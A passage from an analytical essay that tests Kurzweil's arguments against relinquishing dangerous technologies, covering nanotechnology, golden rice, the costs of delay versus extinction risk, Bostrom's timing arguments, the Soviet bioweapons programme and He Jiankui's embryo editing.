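AI Impacts' biggest reason for doubt about these cases is that the money might not have gone to whoever developed the technology. A cooler planet might be worth trillions of dollars, but no firm can charge the world for it. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would likewise come as cleaner air, which a firm can't charge for either. Kurzweil's argument about competition concerns gains that a company or country can keep for itself, so these cases are a weaker test of it than the large sums suggest.

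Geoengineering also shows how quickly such restraint can end. Scientists proposed it in 1974 and then largely avoided the subject until 2006, when a prominent scientist broke the taboo. Although informal, the taboo had delayed the field by about thirty years. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on geoengineering then rose more than twentyfold within two years. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor experiments.

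Nuclear power has recovered more slowly, because people had stopped getting better at building it. In the early years, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of a plant by a roughly constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised building costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn, and plants stayed expensive. According to AI Impacts, safety rules eventually made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Fifty years of restraint can therefore make a technology less tempting, unlike the forbidden machine that gets cheaper every five years. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the necessary progress comes from other fields.

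The strongest brief example came up at the 2003 congressional hearing on nanotechnology. Kurzweil and Langdon Winner, who disagreed about nearly everything else, both mentioned that Zambia had refused genetically modified maize as food aid during a famine. Kurzweil blamed pressure from European activists, while Winner thought a government might have sensible reasons to say no. Whatever the reason, a poor country turned down a technology when it had about as strong an incentive to accept it as one can imagine. But this too was a refusal to use a technology, and farmers elsewhere went on growing the crop.

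Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, though he says many need much more analysis. Such a list may well be too short, because projects that nobody started leave few records. It also can't show how often restraint works without a matching list of failed attempts.

### The fate of molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is the fairest test of Kurzweil's claim because it was his main example. In his testimony, Kurzweil said the golden age of nanotechnology was a couple of decades away, when people would be able to make virtually any product for pennies per pound, reverse pollution, and keep their bodies and brains healthy indefinitely. He forecast that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s, based on the rate at which parts were shrinking.

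He was partly right on the loose definition, which covers anything with key features below about 100 nanometres. Phone chips qualify, and so do the tiny fat particles that carry the genetic material in some Covid-19 vaccines. But most of what people make, from cars to concrete, does not depend on features that small. The shrinking also slowed. At his rate of 5.6 per decade, parts would become about 31 times smaller in twenty years. On the most advanced chips, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates shrank about fivefold, from about 260 nanometres in 2003 to a little under 50 twenty years later.

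By the definition that mattered to Joy, the forecast failed completely. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, let alone one that copies itself. No government banned the work, and no treaty mentions it.

Many chemists had never believed in molecular assemblers. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that they could not work. To control a reaction, he wrote, an assembler would need to hold many atoms at once, and its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, so the machine often could not release an atom in the right place. Smalley also calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make one mole of material, a standard quantity in chemistry that often weighs only a few grams. Without self-replication, an assembler would be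 useless for making anything large.

Drexler and his colleagues replied that the ribosomes in living cells already build molecules precisely and have neither problem. Smalley accepted that ribosomes work, but said they work in water and can make only the materials of living things, not steel or silicon. Drexler answered that he had never proposed Smalley's fingers. His machines would hold the reacting molecules in position mechanically, with no water and no enzymes. The exchange ended angrily and without agreement in a chemistry magazine in December 2003. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children, and Drexler said a false belief in impossibility was holding back American research.

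Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that would have settled their dispute. Drexler was right that the ribosome is a counterexample to the most general form of Smalley's objection. But his technical book described a robotic arm of about four million atoms without specifying which atoms or how to assemble them, so chemists had no design to test.

The dispute mattered because public money was at stake. By 2003 the federal government was spending nearly a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, none of it on self-replicating machines, according to Vicki Colvin's testimony to the House Committee on Science. Colvin also warned that trouble in one part of a field can damage the reputation of the whole field, as had happened in biotechnology. Researchers working on coatings and drug delivery therefore had good reason to distance themselves from Drexler. Congress then asked for a feasibility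 study, and in 2006 the National Research Council reported that nobody could yet reliably predict how well molecular manufacturing would work. It recommended experiments, but no large programme followed.

Christine Peterson had anticipated this, although she also called the technology inexorable. She told the committee that a focused project might succeed in 10 to 15 years, which would have been by 2018 at the latest. The project needed a decision to go ahead and then substantial funding, and she said that disagreement about feasibility was blocking both. Since work could not start until a committee believed in the technology, its development was not inexorable, at least not on any particular timetable.

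Her fear that rivals would take the lead has not come true. The United States in effect delayed, but China, Japan and several European countries spent heavily on nanotechnology in those years without producing an assembler. This counts against Kurzweil's premise about competition, though it could also mean that other governments looked at the chemistry and agreed with Smalley.

The lesson of the failure to build assemblers depends on its cause. If assemblers are impossible, the case is no evidence about whether people can hold back from a technology that works, though it shows that Kurzweil's trends can point to something that will never exist. If assemblers are possible but very hard to build, only his dates were wrong. If Peterson's project would have succeeded, a few budget decisions in a democracy held up a whole field for years, and Kurzweil is wrong that only a tyranny could do it.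 Nobody ran the project, so nobody can be sure, but no other country has built an assembler either, which suggests that difficulty was the main reason.

The incentive was also weaker than Kurzweil assumed. A working assembler would be worth an enormous amount, but a company could not expect to profit from research that might take decades or prove impossible. AI Impacts lists nanotechnology as a plausible case of restraint but has not investigated it. People probably neglected nanotechnology, as they did penicillin in the 1930s, rather than wanting it and refusing to pursue it.

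Kurzweil can still say that someone will build assemblers eventually. Chemists won Nobel Prizes for molecular machines in 2016 and for designing new proteins by computer in 2024, and both lines of work may make Drexler's project easier, roughly as Bostrom's conjecture implies. But if the date can always be pushed back, no outcome could count against the claim. The claim would also be no use against Joy, because he would have welcomed a delay that has already lasted twenty years and is still continuing.

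### Who decides what is inevitable?

Winner objected to the word "inevitable" partly because, in his account, the people with the most to gain from a new technology speak first and loudest, while those with doubts speak later and more hesitantly. He quoted the motto of the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago, "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms."

At the hearing, for example, Gil Gutknecht, vice-chairman of the committee considering whether to fund nanotechnology, said that the country was going to move forward with it whatever its European friends thought. "That is going to happen," he told the witnesses.

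Winner objected less to nanotechnology itself than to the way people were choosing it. He thought researchers had started with powerful tools and then looked for problems to solve, so that one group offered new weapons to the Pentagon and another offered help for the elderly. He wanted Congress to begin with the country's needs. He also preferred technologies with reversible effects. He proposed that small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, hear the experts and report on the issues.

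Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican congressman, told Kurzweil that such panels would create more quagmires and give a platform to the people who had caused the trouble over genetically modified food in Europe. Kurzweil partly took Winner's side. He welcomed public debate, even when some of it was badly informed, but he wanted to limit regulation. Under that approach, the public could discuss a technology but would have little power to refuse it, which was Winner's complaint.

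Winner claimed too much in places. He said that the halt to building nuclear plants in the United States might last for ever, but construction of two new reactors began in Georgia in 2013, and both were running by 2024. His examples, like Brown and Duguid's, are also products that need willing buyers or neighbours, which a secret weapon does not. But within those limits, he was right that public choices had changed what got built.

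In May 2003 Winner wrote to the newsletter NetFuture (2003) that, to everybody's surprise, his citizens' panels had made it into the bill the House had just passed. The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years. The final law also named citizens' panels as one way to consult the public. The panels came too late to affect molecular manufacturing, which scientists and officials had already left out of the federal programme. That exclusion supports Winner's view that people choose their technologies, although the public did not make this choice.

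## What does giving up a field cost in lives and wealth?

Kurzweil predicts that a ban on a whole field would fail, and objects that trying one would deprive people of cures and prosperity. Joy largely agrees about the benefits. He writes that genetic engineering may soon provide treatments, "if not outright cures", for most diseases, and that the GNR technologies together could significantly lengthen people's lives. But he thinks the danger is great enough to justify giving some of this up. Whether Joy is right depends on how much people would lose, and Kurzweil's figures for that are much too high.

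### Golden rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Golden rice has two added genes that restart production in the grain. Scientists developed a prototype in 1999, hoping to help children who eat little besides rice. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) report that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of these children die within a year of losing their sight.

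Golden rice is Kurzweil's main example of the harm that opposition to a technology can do. He uses the upper estimate of half a million children going blind each year, and says that pressure from Greenpeace and other campaigners delayed the rice by at least five years. He also repeats a claim by Patrick Moore, a former Greenpeace leader turned critic, that the delay will blind millions more children. At half a million a year, 2.5 million children would go blind in five years. For the delay to blind even two million, golden rice would have had to prevent at least four-fifths of all cases in the world from the day it was due, including cases in parts of Africa where people eat little rice.

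Kurzweil says that about seven ounces of golden rice a day would give a child all the vitamin A it needs. That was the breeders' goal, but the first golden rice contained too little beta-carotene to meet it, only about 1.6 micrograms per gram. Breeders did not announce lines with about twenty times as much until 2005, the year Kurzweil's book came out. Greenpeace exaggerated in the other direction when it said that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of rice a day, because that figure assumes the child gets no vitamin A from anything else.

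Wesseler and Zilberman made a more careful estimate for India. They assumed that golden rice could have been introduced in 2002 and calculated the harm from a ten-year delay. They measured it in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. By this measure, India loses about 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to vitamin A deficiency. In their pessimistic scenario, golden rice would save about 204,000 of those a year, or 9 per cent. Over ten years, the delay would therefore take away about 2.04 million years of healthy life, or 1.4 million after they discount later losses at 3 per cent a year. This is still a heavy loss, especially as they put the total cost of introducing and maintaining the rice at about $20 million.

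They also modelled the Indian government's choice between approving the rice at once and waiting, for ten years on average, to find out whether a feared harm was real, which they gave a 50% chance. Waiting made sense only if the harm would cost at least $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this sum as a measure of the opponents' power. But their model assumes that the rice was ready and lacked only approval, so it cannot show that opponents caused the delay. An opinion piece in Scientific American, *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, nevertheless used the 1.4 million figure to blame opponents, arguing that everything except the approval process was complete.

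### Was the rice ready?

According to The Ecologist's *Golden rice*, more than 14 years after the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines began work on golden rice, its best varieties still yielded less than otherwise identical rice, and nobody had yet asked regulators to approve it. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay, according to the Washington University news release *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours crop biotechnology, disputes that their published article cleared the activists.

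More direct evidence comes from India, the country in Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate. In *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines*, Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues (2017) studied plants bred by crossing golden rice with Swarna, a popular Indian variety. The new plants had plenty of beta-carotene, but they were dwarfs with pale leaves and produced far less grain. The added genes had landed in the middle of a rice gene that helps move a growth hormone around the plant. Farmers would have had no reason to grow this rice even if nobody had opposed it.

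Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply to their critics in *Golden Rice* that they took the 2002 date from the expectations of experienced breeders. They also blame regulation for much of the trouble with breeding. Regulators approve each insertion of new genes separately, so developers chose one insertion and bred it into local varieties. Testing many insertions side by side would have been quicker, but very expensive under the rules. This is a good reason to think regulation caused some of the delay, but it doesn't justify the 2002 date, because the more nutritious lines came later and breeders then had to cross them into local varieties. If the rice could have reached Indian farmers in 2010, for example, the loss by 2012 would have been about 400,000 years of healthy life before discounting, a fifth of the original estimate.

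Wesseler and Zilberman give a more convincing answer to critics' objection that nobody needs golden rice because other remedies for vitamin A deficiency exist. They agree that nobody would need it if affordable remedies were available everywhere, but the deficiency remains common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and they expect the alternatives to be more expensive.

In the Philippines, opponents did eventually stop the crop. Breeders there worked with a different insertion, GR2E, described in *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines* (Swamy, Marundan and colleagues, 2021). In 2021 the Philippine government became the first in the world to approve commercial growing. Fourteen opponents, including Greenpeace, went to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit until government agencies submit proof of safety. TRT World's *Philippines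 blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports that the judges cited conflicting scientific views, although regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had given the rice favourable food safety assessments.

Reports from 2026 leave golden rice's present status a little unclear. In June, Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* said that regulators had approved a different modified rice despite Supreme Court rulings that had exposed flaws in the country's biosafety rules. In July, ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) described a pilot harvest of golden rice, but its headline is about another crop, so it is poor evidence that farmers may grow golden rice commercially again. Kurzweil's complaint about activists therefore fits the years since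 2024 much better than the years he was writing about.

Kurzweil and Joy don't disagree about golden rice, which Joy called "probably a good thing". Nobody gave up a field in this case either, since campaigners fought one crop while farmers planted other modified crops on a vast scale. The example shows that excessive caution about a useful product can hurt children, which is a reason for better regulation. It counts against Joy's position only if his rules would have stopped golden rice, as a ban on all genetic engineering would.

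### A million lives a year

Kurzweil's largest figure, from a passage on drug regulation, is that the United States loses one million lives for each year that treatments for heart disease are delayed. Heart disease killed about 685,000 Americans in 2003, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. Adding strokes and all other diseases of the heart and blood vessels brings the total to roughly 900,000, which is still below Kurzweil's figure.

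The official total would also be the wrong number to use, because no treatment saves everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those at risk take a new drug and that it prevents a tenth of deaths among them. It would prevent about 34,000 deaths a year, roughly a thirtieth of Kurzweil's figure. Many of the people saved would be old and would die of something else within a few years, so the years of life gained matter as well as the number of deaths prevented.

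Slow adoption is a weaker reason to reduce the estimate than it seems. If doctors take ten years to adopt the drug fully, a one-year delay starts the whole process a year later, and the losses still add up to one full year of benefit. The losses would be smaller only if something better replaced the drug in the meantime.

Part of the delay is also spent learning whether a drug works and is safe. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they are ineffective or harmful. In 1989, researchers halted part of a trial of drugs that doctors were already giving to heart attack patients to steady their heartbeat, because two of the drugs were raising the death rate. An estimate of the lives that faster approval would save should also include the deaths from treatments that more testing would have stopped.

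Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity* has the same problem. It cites about eight million child deaths from vitamin A deficiency during a 12-year delay to golden rice, and raises the question of whether opponents are partly responsible. If golden rice would have saved the same share of these children as in Wesseler and Zilberman's pessimistic scenario for India, the delay would have led to about 700,000 deaths. That would still be terrible, but even this figure assumes that the rice was ready when the delay began.

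### What a ban in 2000 would have cost

More than a quarter of a century has passed since Joy's essay, so we can ask what a complete ban at that time would have cost by now. For genetics, the answer is a great deal. Most of the Covid-19 vaccines used in Europe and North America depended on genetic engineering. In 2022, Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines of all kinds had prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. In 2025, a group led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University put the number at only about 2.5 million up to 2024. Some vaccines consisted of killed virus and needed no genetic engineering, so only part of either figure would be a loss from the ban. But even a million deaths would be a very high price. (If the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, which nobody has proved or ruled out, the deaths it caused would belong on the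 other side of the account.)

Giving up molecular nanotechnology would have lost almost no lives or wealth so far, because nobody has built an assembler. The loss from giving up a technology depends heavily on whether it would have worked, and people have to decide before they know that.

The cost in wealth is harder to estimate. Kurzweil says that technology "produces roads paved with gold" and that giving up technological advance would be economic suicide, but he doesn't estimate the loss from giving up one field. Suppose a field would raise economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent. After thirty years without it, incomes would be about 14 per cent lower than with it, but still about 80 per cent higher than at the start. That would not be economic suicide, but it would be a serious loss, especially in poor countries, where extra income pays for food and clean water.

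Kurzweil also points out that two centuries ago women in Sweden, then the country with the longest life expectancy, could expect to live about 35 years. By 2005 Japanese women could expect to live almost 85, an average gain of three months a year. Much of that gain came from clean water, better food and early vaccines, so a country that gave up one new field would not lose all future gains of this kind. It would lose most of them only if Kurzweil is right that the fields are too closely connected for anyone to give up just one.

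### How much danger would a delay have to remove?

Delaying a life-saving technology can be justified if the delay lowers the risk of human extinction enough. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that 6 million more people die for each year it is delayed. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it loses.

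| Share of deaths the technology would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify one year | Fall needed to justify ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 600,000 | 0.0075 percentage points | 0.075 percentage points |
| 10 per cent | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points | 0.75 percentage points |
| All | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points | 7.5 percentage points |

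Counting years of life would make delay easier to justify. If the people the technology saves gained ten more years on average, and the average person would lose forty to extinction, the threshold for the middle row would fall to about 0.019 percentage points for each year of delay.

These thresholds are far smaller than the risks that Joy and Kurzweil discuss. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is 30 per cent or more, and quotes Kurzweil's view that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through". On Leslie's estimate, a one-year delay in the middle row would break even if it removed one four-hundredth of the risk. Kurzweil therefore can't rely on lost cures alone, because by his own account the danger is large enough that even a modest reduction would outweigh them.

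Kurzweil could respond by lowering his estimate of the danger. If the total risk were below 0.075 per cent, even a delay that removed all of it would cause more deaths than it prevented. He instead relies on his claim that a ban would drive research underground and leave people no safer.

### People who do not exist yet

The calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives delay would prevent if possible future people count as much as living ones, and his estimate seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed. He imagined people settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10^13 stars. With ten billion people around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives.

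Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because extinction would destroy that whole future while a delay would lose only a small part of it. If the future could last a billion years and each year had equal value, a ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of that value. The delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom gave a similar figure and concluded that people who want the most good overall should put safety far ahead of speed.

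This reasoning makes the lost cures almost irrelevant, but it doesn't show that Joy's ban is right. If the ban raised the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, it would be wrong by the same reasoning, and nobody can measure effects that small. The reasoning also assumes that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Someone who rejects that view can still think extinction would be terrible for the people it kills, and would go back to thresholds like those in the table.

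In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers when to develop AI far more capable than any human, counting only the effects on people alive today. He compares the decision to a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. In his simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence arrived safely and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it would then raise life expectancy even if the chance that it killed everyone were as high as 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

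The 97 per cent figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, so it counts more against a permanent ban than against a delay. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, the bottom row of the table roughly applies, and waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. That is ten times the threshold in the middle row, but early safety work might well achieve it. Bostrom's fuller models allow for such progress, and under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warned, however, that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

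His result also depends on an enormous medical benefit. If superintelligence added just twenty years to the average life, building it would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were below 33 per cent. Still, the two papers show why people with similar beliefs about the danger can disagree about delay. Someone who cares about the whole future will accept a very long wait for a little more safety, while a sick person hoping for a cure may reasonably prefer to take the risk.

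### Can people keep the cures and give up the danger?

These calculations assume that delaying the dangerous technology also delays the cures. If people could have most of the cures without the dangerous part, giving up that part would sacrifice far fewer lives and much less wealth. Kurzweil claims that the two are too entangled to separate at the level of a whole field. The historical examples give mixed support for this claim.

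Nuclear medicine is a good example of separating a technology's benefits from its dangers. Hospitals perform tens of millions of scans a year with technetium-99m, a radioactive tracer. For decades, the main producers made its parent isotope from highly enriched uranium, which is also usable in a bomb. By 2023 the largest suppliers had switched to low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons. The change took many years and cost money, but patients could still get the scans.

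Animal organs are a more complicated case. Kurzweil describes a moratorium by transplant surgeons on putting animal organs into people, for fear that dormant HIV-like viruses would spread from the animals. He complains that it could delay help for the millions who die each year of heart, kidney and liver disease, and mentions entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt's proposal to replace it with guidelines and regulations. In 2017 researchers reported that they had used gene editing to disable the retroviruses carried in the DNA of piglets. Surgeons have since transplanted pig hearts and kidneys into a small number of patients. The first man to receive a modified pig heart, in 2022, died after two months, and doctors found a different pig virus in the organ. So scientists needed genetic engineering to remove much of the treatment's danger. This supports both a temporary halt to one procedure and Kurzweil's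 view that giving up the whole field would prevent people from making it safer.

Kurzweil's best evidence that useful and dangerous research are entangled is an Australian experiment from 2001. Researchers trying to make mice infertile to control their numbers added a gene to the mousepox virus and accidentally made a virus that the mousepox vaccine could not stop. A reviewer looking for weapons research might easily have approved the project as pest control. The accident shows how hard it is to identify dangerous research in advance, but not that people need vaccine-resistant viruses to control mice.

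The same information can sometimes be used for both good and harm. Kurzweil notes that scientists sequenced the SARS virus within 31 days of the outbreak, which quickly led to a test for carriers. A genetic sequence may also help someone who wants to rebuild a virus. Nobody can separate the useful part from the harmful part, though a government could restrict who sees the sequence.

Tracing successful treatments back through the research that made them possible would provide better evidence. If only a few had relied on work that a proposed ban would have forbidden, such as experiments that make viruses more infectious, people could give up that work and keep most of the benefits. If most had relied on it, Kurzweil would be right about that part of the field. Researchers could also give reviewers old proposals without the results and see whether they could pick out the ones that turned out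 to be dangerous. If the reviewers missed projects like the mousepox experiment, a narrow ban would allow some dangerous research, and a ban wide enough to prevent it would also stop much useful work.

Another test is to compare countries with different rules. If a country restricted a line of research and new treatments kept arriving there at the same rate, that would be some evidence that the benefits do not depend on that research, unless the country was importing the treatments from places without the restriction. A fall in the rate would be harder to interpret, because researchers might have moved abroad and continued their work there.

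## Does a ban push research underground and leave it to the least scrupulous?

Some people might accept losing a few cures in return for more safety. Kurzweil claims that a ban would not make them safer, because it would push research underground.

The claim has three parts: people continue the banned work in secret, those who continue it are less scrupulous, and the world is then less safe because defenders fall behind. Each can be true without the next. The physicists in the United States who agreed in 1940 to withhold papers on uranium kept working in secret, but they were the same people as before. Less scrupulous people may take up the work and not succeed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed. To show that a ban defeats its own purpose, Kurzweil needs evidence for all three parts.

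### The treaty and the programme that broke it

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced it was ending its biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony by a historian of the Soviet programme, says the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty against them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Joy cites the American renunciation as a success for relinquishment.

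At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. From 1975 the programme violated the convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken. It employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, provided the cover, and many of its plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products.

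No senior insider reached the West until October 1989, when the director of one of the main institutes defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg says that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to close it, but left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, thinks the affair was possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War.

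The Soviet programme is excellent evidence that people can carry on banned work in secret, on a vast scale and for many years, but much weaker evidence that a ban pushes work underground. The programme was already secret, and the reasons for expanding it had little to do with the treaty. By the late 1960s, Soviet military leaders had plenty of nuclear weapons and were losing interest in biological ones. Smithson reports that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist well connected in the Kremlin, changed their minds by arguing that the latest biotechnology should be used in weapons. Stalin's interference had ruined much of Soviet biology, and Carus adds that biologists used the army's interest to get money for their field.

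The treaty may still have made the weapons more attractive. Biopreparat's director said they gave a surprise advantage and cost very little compared with other weapons. The surprise was greater if the other side had disarmed, and von Neumann had predicted in 1955 that whoever broke a ban would gain in this way. This is a better argument than Kurzweil's for expecting secret work, because it explains why a government would want to cheat even if it had little interest in the technology before the ban.

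From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After November 1969, without telling other agencies, they also sent messages through a double agent claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. Officials stopped this in mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas suggested the false stories may have led to a large expansion of work on one Soviet weapon. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the stories did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Both views could be right, since the stories could have affected the scale of the violation without affecting the decision itself.

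If Soviet officials believed the stories, they thought they were matching a rival that was cheating too. Inspectors might have reassured them, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed the British draft's provision for on-site verification when they negotiated the final text. They also removed a ban on research. The convention therefore forbids biological weapons but not the underlying research, which makes it much narrower than the bans Kurzweil had in mind.

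### Who worked in the secret laboratories?

Kurzweil gives terrorists as his example of the people who would take over banned research. In this case a government took it over, and most of the scientists who worked for it don't fit his description either.

Smithson, who visited 16 of the facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, says the programme recruited the best graduates of the top Soviet universities. Most accepted jobs studying how bacteria and viruses cause disease. They learned about the weapons only after receiving a higher security clearance, when their superiors told them the work was for defence against an aggressive American programme. After the next clearance, they learned their own programme was offensive. One vomited within minutes of finding out what the programme was. Many objected but believed they could not leave without extreme consequences.

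Kurzweil is more convincing when he says that hidden research would be free of "ethics or regulation". In the Soviet weapons programme, the secret police spied on the staff, censors controlled the press, and a scientist with doubts had nobody to tell. The result was visible in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Jacques Hymans notes that tens of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Open laboratories also have accidents, but doctors and neighbours have a better chance of finding out what happened.

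Iraq's programme fits Kurzweil's claim better. It began with reasonably good scientists, but Saddam Hussein's government soon replaced many of them with loyal members of the ruling party. The replacements were probably less scrupulous and certainly less competent. Hidden programmes often have this problem because their leaders have to choose people who won't talk.

The claim that a ban leaves research to the least scrupulous is also close to a truism. Any ban, including a law against burglary, leaves the banned activity to people willing to break it. The important questions are how many such people there are and how much they can do.

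The collapse of the Soviet Union gave terrorists and rogue states an unusual opportunity to hire experts from its secret programme. Yet Leitenberg writes that virtually no proliferation seems to have come from the programme, and as far as anyone knows, its deadly expertise did not end up where Kurzweil feared. American and European money, which helped to convert many of the institutes to civilian work, is probably part of the reason.

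### What the secret programme achieved

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) describes hugely expensive research that did nothing for the Soviet Union's security. In 1990, after nearly two decades of work on genetic engineering, the country's stocks still consisted of traditional, unmodified strains. It could not deliver them to any part of the United States except Alaska, so the targets would have been in Europe and China.

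Carus, however, finds it hard to believe that so large a programme had such limited military capabilities, and points out that the historians could describe only two weapons. They found code names for other projects but could not discover what these were. Russia still keeps much of the record secret, so the programme may have achieved more than outsiders know.

Secrecy itself was one reason for the poor results. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that hiding a programme keeps knowledge from spreading among the people working in it. Much of what scientists know is tacit knowledge, which cannot be fully written down and is learned by working beside someone who already has it. Soviet scientists were told not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories. In her later book of the same title, which Eden and colleagues discuss, she describes long delays and repeated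 failures when the United States and the Soviet Union moved work between sites. Aum Shinrikyo had the same trouble when it moved its laboratory from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention. She concludes that secrecy greatly raised the cost of the Soviet programme and made the science worse.

Hymans asks how the Soviets accomplished anything if their programme was as badly organised as the book says. He suggests that the programme's enormous size may have helped by giving scientists room to avoid interference from Moscow. He also objects that armies want a weapon they can aim, with quick and predictable effects that spare their own troops. A weapon meant only to kill as many people as possible needs none of this and may be easier to make. Joy's lone attacker would not care about precision, so the Soviet army's difficulties are weaker evidence that such an attacker would fail than they seem.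 Hymans still thinks that a lone terrorist building such a weapon in a basement is a Hollywood fantasy.

Lynn Eden, who introduces the discussion, also cautions that most of the evidence predates easy gene editing, and that nobody yet knows how much of the old laboratory skill the new tools will make unnecessary.

### Would open Western work have made anyone safer?

If Kurzweil is right that a ban makes defenders fall behind, the West would have been safer if it had kept its biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes, so Western scientists gave up only offensive work and could go on developing vaccines, drugs and detectors. More offensive work might have helped them recognise what the Soviet Union was doing, since defenders need some idea of what an attacker can make.

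But the Soviet programme had learned a lot from the American one. Leitenberg says that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969. After the Second World War, Soviet scientists drew on two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme. The US Department of Defense published technical details of its weapons in 1962 and 1972, and the Soviet Union apparently obtained and copied them. If the Americans had carried on and published at the same rate, they would probably have helped the Soviet programme more than their own defences.

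If the Americans had continued in secret, they would have revealed less, but other defenders would have learned nothing from the work. More American experiments also would not have shown which weapons the Soviet Union had chosen, which the West learned mainly from defectors. The Soviet record therefore supports Kurzweil's point about cheating, but it gives little reason to think that the side that kept its word would have been safer without the treaty.

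### He Jiankui and the edited babies

Embryo editing offers a much smaller-scale test of the claim that bans push research underground. In November 2018, at an international summit on genome editing, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The changes were heritable, meaning the girls could pass them on to their children. A third edited baby was born in 2019.

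Chinese guidelines already forbade He Jiankui's experiment, and he had kept it secret from most of his colleagues. In December 2019 a court found that he and two others had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison. The experiment had little medical point because, although the girls' father had HIV, doctors can already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm. So a banned experiment went ahead in secret, carried out by someone less scrupulous than the scientists who had held back.

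But the secrecy did not last, because he wanted the credit. Scientists who break a rule for fame have to reveal themselves to get it. A private clinic would not need to reveal itself, and an edited child looks like any other, so there could be unreported cases.

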